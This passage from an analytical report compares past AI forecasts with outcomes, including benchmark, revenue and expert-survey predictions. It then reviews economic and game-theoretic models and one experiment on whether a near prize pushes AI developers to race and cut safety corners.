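In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, which scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have come due.

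The participants also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Across these and the olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The same advances in language models probably helped with all four results, so the forecasting errors are not independent. The participants overestimated another new technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, so general caution about new technology alone doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI.

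A more recent forecast went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best model would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 amounts to about two, and a difference of three problems is weak evidence about progress in general.

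Published AI researchers did better on a broader list. In 2016 AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts six and a half years later and judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, compared with the roughly 9 that the forecasts implied.

Six of the ten came before the year in which the researchers had given them an even chance, which was 2026 in every case:

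- writing simple Python code
- transcribing speech as well as people
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- making a video from a photograph
- explaining its own moves in a game

When Levermore checked, eight tasks had passed the year by which forecasters gave AI a 50% chance of doing them, and AI had done four. It could win at poker, sort long lists, group unfamiliar objects and answer factual questions better than experts. It still could not fold laundry as well as a person or, under the survey's conditions, win at StarCraft, win at Angry Birds or learn Atari games in 20 minutes. Four out of eight is the result one would expect if the 50% forecasts were well calibrated.

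Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. The score worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore multiplied every forecast wait by 1.5, and to 0.29 when he divided every wait by 1.5. So the researchers' forecasts were not systematically too early or too late, but they were only a little more accurate than always answering 50%. AI had progressed faster than they forecast in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The benchmarks that surprised the tournament's participants were all tests of text or mathematics.

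Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the surveys. Researchers surveyed after 2016 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the tasks, but an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

People who follow AI closely have come nearer to the mark on tests. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began collecting forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

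| Question | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
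| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, possibly because some of its problems are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, so the forecast of 88% may have been nearly impossible to meet.

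The forecasters made their largest errors on questions other than the benchmarks. They expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was, and revenue was almost twice their forecast. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, as the bolder forecasters expected, would have given only $19.2 billion.

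### What builders promised for 2025

Company leaders have mostly erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. One came true, and the four that did not include one each by Amodei, Musk and Altman. These verdicts are only a starting point, because the site names no author, uses language models to check its verdicts and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

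In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Anthropic put the share of its own code written by Claude at more than 80% in May 2026, so his prediction was too early even for a company that uses AI more than most. But Anthropic also says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so a prediction of little change would have been much further off.

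In January 2025 Altman wrote, more cautiously, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Strictly speaking, a statement that something might happen cannot turn out false, but that is also a good reason not to give him credit for it. He later said that building whole applications with AI was not yet mainstream at the start of 2026, which suggests that the change came after 2025.

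Musk's forecast is the easiest to judge. He expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In August 2026 he was still predicting that AI would be superhuman at digital work by the end of 2027, so he evidently did not think his earlier forecast had come true.

The AI Futures Project also predicted faster progress than occurred, but it published a far more detailed forecast and then graded it. It judged that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*, and later changed this to "more like 75%". If the ratio held steady, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the pace, or 32 months at 75%. But the scenario's events speed up sharply once AI automates research, so a delay in reaching that point matters more than a slightly slower pace before it.

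### How tests can fall early while the goal stays away

A machine can pass a test without having the general ability that people hoped the test would measure, and chess is the classic example. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field in which the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1997 a computer that could only play chess beat the world champion.

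The same person can therefore expect AI to pass tests later than it does and to reach human level sooner than it does. For example, a researcher might believe that five hard problems stand between her and human-level AI and that each will take four years, so she predicts it in 20 years. If there are in fact 20 problems and each takes two years, AI passes each test in half the time she expected, but reaching human level takes 40 years, twice as long as she expected. She knows about the first five problems because someone has already turned them into tests. The other 15 become visible only when machines can solve the first five and still fall short of human level.

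Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model can beat the experts' score on RE-Bench without being able to run a research project. Developers also work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which means the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart.

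In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The site AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But the rise in employment doesn't show that Hinton was wrong about performance, because hospitals could still need radiologists for other work even if a program read scans better than they did.

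Models were evidently becoming more useful, not just better at tests. Revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025 and beat the forecasts by more than any test score did, and customers would have little reason to pay for AI that had improved only at tests. But revenue does not measure how many obstacles to human-level AI remain, since a tool can be worth billions while people still do most of the work.

Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Another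 year of correct benchmark forecasts would not settle which group is right.

### Whether insiders have beaten outsiders

A fair comparison between company insiders and everyone else would require both groups to give probabilities on the same questions at the same time, and the outcomes to be known. Almost no such forecasts exist. Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

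The 2022 tournament comes closest to testing whether knowing the technology improves forecasts. Its domain experts gave more than twice the probability that superforecasters did to the advances AI actually made, which suggests that their knowledge helped. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The domain experts were also not necessarily company employees with access to unreleased models.

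Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, but the forecasts came from Metaculus users, and there is no matching set from company leaders. Leaders' public predictions rarely include a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

There are also far too few of these predictions to compare insiders with outsiders. If insiders were right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and outsiders about 50%, it would take roughly 200 independent forecasts from each group for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. AI Forecast Ledger has five settled predictions. In the one that came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, bet his colleague Paul Christiano that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought this more likely than Christiano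 did.

Insiders' and outsiders' estimates have moved in different directions. Sandkühler and colleagues report that the Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By February 2026 it had moved later, to July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal newsletter. By late July it was October 2032, still later than in 2025. Between February and July, the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, moved from February 2028 to August 2028. Over the same months, Hassabis went from predicting AGI in five to ten years to predicting it in about 2030.

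This disagreement can't be settled yet, because the milestones differ and none of the dates has arrived. One small test will be the 2022 tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%, so if the builders' current dates are right, both groups of outsiders will have been badly wrong. The tournament's results so far offer little help in deciding whom to believe, because the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100.

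## Why a near prize can make competitors hurry: the models

A company that believes human-level AI is three years away has different incentives from one that expects to wait thirty. Economists and AI researchers study these incentives with mathematical models of races. The models help identify the beliefs that would make hurrying worthwhile, though they can't predict what a particular company will do.

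### Discounting and reciprocity

Most people would rather have money soon than the same amount later. If a company discounts continuously at 10% a year, a prize worth 100 in *t* years is worth 100 × e^(−0.1*t*) today. That comes to about 5 if the prize is thirty years away and 74 if it is three years away.

Suppose the company could spend 2 now on extra staff and chips to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points. The extra chance is worth 7.4 today if the prize is three years away, but only 0.5 if it is thirty years away, so the company would pay for it only if the prize were near.

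Discounting explains spending better than it explains recklessness. A shortcut might require no spending today but create a risk that the finished system fails and destroys the prize. The company would suffer that loss when it would otherwise have collected the prize, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss equally. The shortcut is therefore equally tempting whether the prize is three or thirty years away.

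A near finish can also undermine restraint between rivals. Suppose two companies decide every quarter whether to test their models thoroughly or to cheat by skimping on tests. If both test thoroughly, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats, it gets 5 and its careful rival gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1.

In a single quarter, each company does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Over many quarters, though, each can threaten to cheat forever once the other has done so. Cheating then gains 2 immediately and costs 2 in every later quarter. If *w* is how much the next quarter counts compared with this one, restraint holds when

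2 ≤ 2(*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …) = 2*w*/(1 − *w*)

This requires *w* to be at least 0.5.

*w* depends partly on how likely the contest is to continue into the next quarter. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that someone will win and end the contest, *w* can be as high as 0.95, which is enough for the threat to work, but if the chance is 60%, *w* is at most 0.4, which is too low. A larger payoff for cheating also makes restraint harder. If the payoff for cheating against a careful rival were 50 instead of 5, *w* would have to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96.

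### A race of many steps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race with a large final prize and smaller rewards along the way. Two teams each need to complete *W* development steps. In every round, each team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and completes one step per round, while unsafe work avoids that cost and completes *s* steps.

Each round, the teams share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together split it. A team that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. A team that works unsafely half the time runs half that risk.

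An unsafe team finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, so a prize of *B* adds an average of *sB*/*W* to its earnings per round. If nobody checks for unsafe work, the average payoffs per round are:

| Team | Rival | Team's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p*) × [*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)] |
| Safe | Unsafe | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*) × [*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2] |

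The race is near, in this model, when *B*/*W* is much larger than *b*, so that the final prize matters more than the income along the way. Han and colleagues use *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. With these values and a setback risk of 0.6, the formulas give:

| Steps (*W*) | *B*/*W* | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 51 | 61 | 0.6 | 31 |
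| 2,500 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the 100-step race, a team earns more by working unsafely whatever its rival does, but both teams would earn more if both worked safely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the single quarter of testing. At 2,500 steps, *B*/*W* equals *b*, and the temptation to work unsafely is smaller but remains. In the million-step race, a team with a safe rival does slightly better by working safely too. With these numbers, the better response to a safe rival changes from unsafe to safe work at 25,000 steps.

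Han and colleagues simulate 100 virtual teams that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than assuming that teams work all this out. They also include conditionally safe teams, which start safely and then copy their rival's previous move. With a setback risk of 0.6, unsafe teams took over in the near race, while safe and conditionally safe teams did so in the distant one. Retaliation comes too late in a near race, because the unsafe team gains a lead in the first round and a rival that then switches to unsafe work never catches up.

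### Why nearness does not always lead to unsafe work

When the prize is near, *b* and *c* are small enough to ignore. Two safe teams then earn more than two unsafe teams if 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safe work spreads through the population if it earns more than unsafe work against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one, so the condition is 1/2 > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), or

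*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which gives three zones:

- **Risk below 0.33:** teams work unsafely, and on average they earn more than if everyone worked safely.
- **Risk from 0.33 to 0.78:** teams work unsafely, although all of them would earn more if everyone worked safely.
- **Risk above 0.78:** safe work spreads even though the prize is near, because a setback is too likely.

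Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is near, regulators should enforce safety only in the middle zone. But their payoffs include only the developers' earnings, so harm to bystanders could justify regulation at much lower risks.

The lower threshold also depends on averaging payoffs per round. This makes a prize count for 1.5 times as much if a team finishes in two-thirds of the time, as though the team could immediately start another race. For a single prize discounted at 10% a year, finishing in two years instead of three adds only about 10.5% to its value. The thresholds then become roughly 0.10 and 0.70, so everyone gains from unsafe work in a smaller part of the range, and the dilemma covers more of it.

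A 78% chance of losing everything is a very high threshold for choosing caution, and the threshold rises with the number of teams. For *N* teams, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With five teams and the same speed advantage, it is 0.94. It rises because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team wins the race.

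Han and colleagues also model a case in which a setback to the unsafe team hits its safe rival too. This hardly changes these results, because a safe team that has lost a near race has almost nothing left for the setback to destroy.

Their findings about the distant race are less secure. They conclude that teams can be too cautious when the prize is far off, and that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. In their formulas, if nobody checks for unsafe work, safe work is better for the group when the risk of a setback is above 0.5, but conditionally safe teams spread when it is above 0.25, so teams are too cautious between the two values. However, the formulas exempt conditionally safe teams from setbacks after they switch to unsafe work. If these teams faced the same risk as other unsafe teams, their threshold would also be 0.5, and the excess caution would disappear.

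### The gap between competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams but leaves out the distance to the goal. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *q* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *q*, its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

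A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *qe*. But the team also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *qe*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

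*q* = *μ*/(*en*) and the risk of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *q* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the greatest risks. The overall risk of disaster is

1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]

as long as *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1. Above that, it is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/[(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*].

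If all the capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let *Δ* be the gap between them. To overtake a leader with safety *q*, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below *q* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *q* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *q*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gives up if *q* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader reduces its safety to exactly that level. When *μ* is at least *e*, averaging over all possible gaps gives a risk of

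1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*]

With *μ* = 2, capability can vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
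| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge usually raise the risk in this model. But when teams know only their own capability, with *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Making every team's capability public can also reduce the risk when *μ* and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk falls from 78% to 67%.

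Each team in the model chooses once, and no formula includes a date, so a goal two years away is as dangerous as one twenty years away if everything else is the same. When capabilities are public, the danger depends on the leader's gap instead. At full enmity, a gap of 0.2 means an 80% risk of disaster, while a gap of 1 means no risk.

A near goal could still raise the danger indirectly. If most of the hard research is finished, skill may matter less and shortcuts more, which would lower *μ*. Teams may also feel more enmity as the goal approaches. Neither effect follows from the model itself.

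A company can reduce enmity by promising its rivals a share of the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses this model to study such promises. In the table, halving enmity among five fully informed teams reduces the risk from 67% to 45%.

### When competitors speed up or give up

Economists' models of patent races include both the competitors' distance from the prize and the gap between them. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) studied two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. They found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up.

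A small example shows how large these changes can be. Suppose the patent is worth 1 and both firms discount at 10% a year. A firm that chooses effort *x* makes an average of *x* breakthroughs a year and spends *x*²/2 a year. If each firm chooses its best effort given what the other is doing, their efforts are:

| Position | Firm A's effort | Firm B's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both need two breakthroughs | 0.35 | 0.35 |
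| A needs one and B needs two | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Both need one breakthrough | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The race is most intense when the finish is near and the gap between the firms is small. When the firms are level, their effort doubles as they move from two breakthroughs away to one. But if only firm A advances, firm B's effort falls below its starting level, because B now has to catch up before it can win.

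Followers in this example keep working because luck might help them. If each step instead takes a known amount of work, a tiny lead can be enough to make the follower quit, as the economists Harris and Vickers found in several models in the 1980s. The leader can match anything the follower does, so a follower that continued would be spending money on a race it is certain to lose. Once the follower quits, the leader has less reason to hurry.

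The result changes if a follower can overtake in a single jump. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that firms compete vigorously when the one behind has a chance of pulling ahead. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower that falls far enough behind switches from the standard technology to a "crazy" one, and a single success with either puts it in the lead. Making the crazy technology cheaper increases the follower's effort when the gap is large. It reduces effort when the gap is small, because falling behind does less harm and a big lead is worth less.

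Participants in laboratory experiments follow part of this pattern. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most when they were tied and least when they were behind. But players who invest less are not necessarily more careful, as the title of a 2026 experiment suggests: *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### Launching before the rival does

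Competitors can also hurry by launching early instead of working harder, which economists call preemption. Suppose two firms can launch a product at any time in the next five years. Being first is worth 100 in year 5, when the product will be finished, and 20 less for each year before that. Being second is always worth 20.

If one firm plans to launch in year 5, the other does better by launching slightly earlier, which gives the first firm a reason to move earlier still. This continues back to year 1, when being first is also worth only 20. Neither firm launches before then, because the product isn't yet good enough to justify rushing. Each firm ends up with 20, although they could have averaged 60 by waiting until year 5 and tossing a coin for who went first. Fudenberg and Tirole analysed contests of this kind in 1985.

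Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that would hurt both competitors. Suppose an AI is worth *V* if it works safely, which it does with probability *π*. Otherwise it causes damage of *D* to each competitor. Launching costs *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

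The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better when *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is. But launching has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region".

For example, suppose the AI has an 80% chance of working safely, launching it costs 10, the damage if it fails is 500, and the follower gets no share. Each competitor prefers leading to following once *V* passes 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only when *V* is above 137.5. At *V* = 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each would rather lead. If the damage were 1,000, the lower threshold would still be 12.5 but the upper one would rise to 262.5.

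This result assumes that the rival will launch if you do not. Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability *r*, and that nothing happens if neither does. Waiting loses an average of 100*r*, so launching at *V* = 100 makes sense only if *r* is above 30%. If the damage is 1,000, launching loses 130 and waiting loses 200*r*, so *r* has to exceed 65%. So a larger disaster does deter launching when the rival might hold back.

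Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice competitors face before a race starts, while Tan's covers competitors who are already racing. Two governments could therefore accept the same facts about the danger but act differently if one believes a race is inevitable and the other thinks it can still prevent it.

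A developer has more reason to launch first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Both developers can believe this, though at least one must be wrong. If a developer thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, it will expect launching first to prevent damage worth 0.1 × 500 = 50 on average. That is more than the launch cost, so the developer would want to launch first even if the AI were worth nothing.

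Tan also considers competitors that can check each other's progress. If the leader knows its rival is years from launching, it can take time for safety. If a follower learns that the leader is about to launch, it may rush out an unsafe system. Inspections could therefore reduce the pressure to hurry early in a race but increase it near the end.

### Whether the assumptions fit AI

In most of these models, the winner gets nearly all of the prize. In Han and colleagues' near race, a team that is 1% faster wins everything, so the dilemma arises at setback risks from 0.01 to 0.67. When one team is 1.5 times as fast as the other, the range is 0.33 to 0.78. If those teams instead split the final prize in proportion to their speed, 60% to 40%, the upper threshold would fall to about 0.45, removing most of the dilemma.

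In Tan's model, the loser needs a larger share. With damage of 500, the two competitors would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the loser received at least about 48% of the AI's value.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They argue that dominance might require a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by copying the leader's models, stealing them or sabotaging its data centres. They rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

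A runaway speed-up in AI research could still create a large lead before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the speed-up would also make the AI harder to control, and that a country would gain nothing from its lead if it lost control of its AI.

The models also assume that competitors can recognise the finish. Real companies disagree about whether anyone has already reached it, as Brockman and Legg do. If no single achievement ends the contest, competitors can keep punishing one another for cheating, which supports restraint. But a company that thinks any new model could be decisive may treat every release as the last round. Han and colleagues acknowledge that AGI probably requires solving several problems, each with its own race.

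The assumption that safety slows development is more plausible for tests that delay a release than for work that prevents failures. If skipping precautions makes each step 1.5 times as fast but causes mistakes that add half as many steps again, the team gains no time. Han and colleagues leave this possibility out of their calculations, although they mention that unsafe work could lengthen the race. A company might also cut corners because it wrongly believes this saves time.

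### The case for racing, and the reply

Some people accept that AGI would be dangerous but still think their country should race to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing in detail, then argue against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. If an authoritarian rival is racing or likely to race, the argument goes, a democracy that holds back could lose its security and its freedom.

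Supporters of racing add that safe AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and may need them as assistants, so their progress would slow too. Finally, they argue that if AI can rapidly improve itself, a small lead could soon become decisive.

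Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a table of payoffs, and then change the numbers in two stages:

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| With the full dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| With doubts about domination as well | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

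They give a mutual race a lower payoff because it could cause several kinds of catastrophe. Even an AI that does what its owners want could help someone seize power, and fear of a rival's AGI could provoke a preventive war. Technical research alone cannot solve these problems. Laws, treaties and public debate take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much. Racing also weakens technical safety work, because finding that a model is dangerous helps only if its developer is willing to stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

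Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with the final set of numbers. This is true only of strict dominance, because a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. If the country's choice had no effect on its rival's, even a slight chance that the rival would race would therefore make racing the better choice.

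Their more important argument is that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The two philosophers intend the final payoffs mainly as a ranking, but treating them as exact amounts shows how much restraint would have to change the rival's behaviour. If racing makes the rival certain to race, a country that races gets 1. A country that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, so holding back is better as long as it brings the rival's chance of racing below two thirds. With the payoffs from the original case for racing, that chance would have to be below one third. Restraint can therefore be sensible even on the assumptions of people who favour racing, but only if it makes the rival much less likely to race.

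Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries could strengthen this effect with agreements that each side can verify, and penalties for breaking them. They also consider threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, but worry that these could escalate into war. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

The practical dispute is therefore partly about what China intends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. The argument for holding back also applies less easily to companies. A company that holds back may influence one competitor, but in a field of five it has to influence the other four, and it can't threaten them with sanctions or sabotage.

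## What experiments and earlier technology races show

Mathematical models of races assume that competitors work out which strategy benefits them most and then follow it. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, but most test only one part of the problem. Some vary the distance to the finish, others vary the gap between competitors, and few let participants cut corners on safety. Earlier technology races had real stakes, but researchers can't rerun them with one condition changed.

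### A race with safe and unsafe steps

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". Han had also co-written the model of a many-step race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both chose safe, 2 each if both chose unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one.

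As in Han's model, a setback wiped out everything a player had earned, and the risk of one rose in proportion to how often the player chose the unsafe option. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Both predictions failed, as players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time from the second round on, and their appetite for risk did not predict these choices.

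The group with a 10% maximum risk chose unsafe development more often, 64% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and recruited it separately. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum and 43% of the group with a 90% maximum. The maximum risk has no significant direct effect once the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics.

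The rules may explain why the maximum mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses safe. A player who does the same will tie and earn 59 points. If she chooses unsafe once, she finishes half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. With a 90% maximum, her setback risk is then 10%, and her expected earnings rise to about 99 points. With a 60% maximum, they rise to about 103, so the temptation is almost the same in both groups.

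When their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. Such patterns are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, since some will appear by chance in any large set of comparisons. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals' choices. If a player had just chosen safe and her rival had just chosen unsafe, her odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high as if the rival had also chosen safe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

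The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After both players had chosen safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant when the analysis included players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it left them out (*p* = 0.113). After both had chosen unsafe, the player ahead was estimated to be more likely to choose unsafe again. A simpler analysis that pools all the rounds also links being ahead with more unsafe choices.

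The setback rule also gave players who were behind a reason to choose unsafe. Setbacks affected only winners, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher points each round without danger, whereas a real company in last place can still cause an accident.

None of this shows whether a near finish makes people hurry, because Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary the distance to the goal. After round five, each round had the same one-in-five chance of being the last, so the expected end never came any closer. The experiment is evidence about the gap between competitors and how they react to each other. To test distance, the researchers could give some pairs a fixed finish after six steps and others one after thirty, and compare how often each group chose unsafe development at the start.

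### Running faster near the reward

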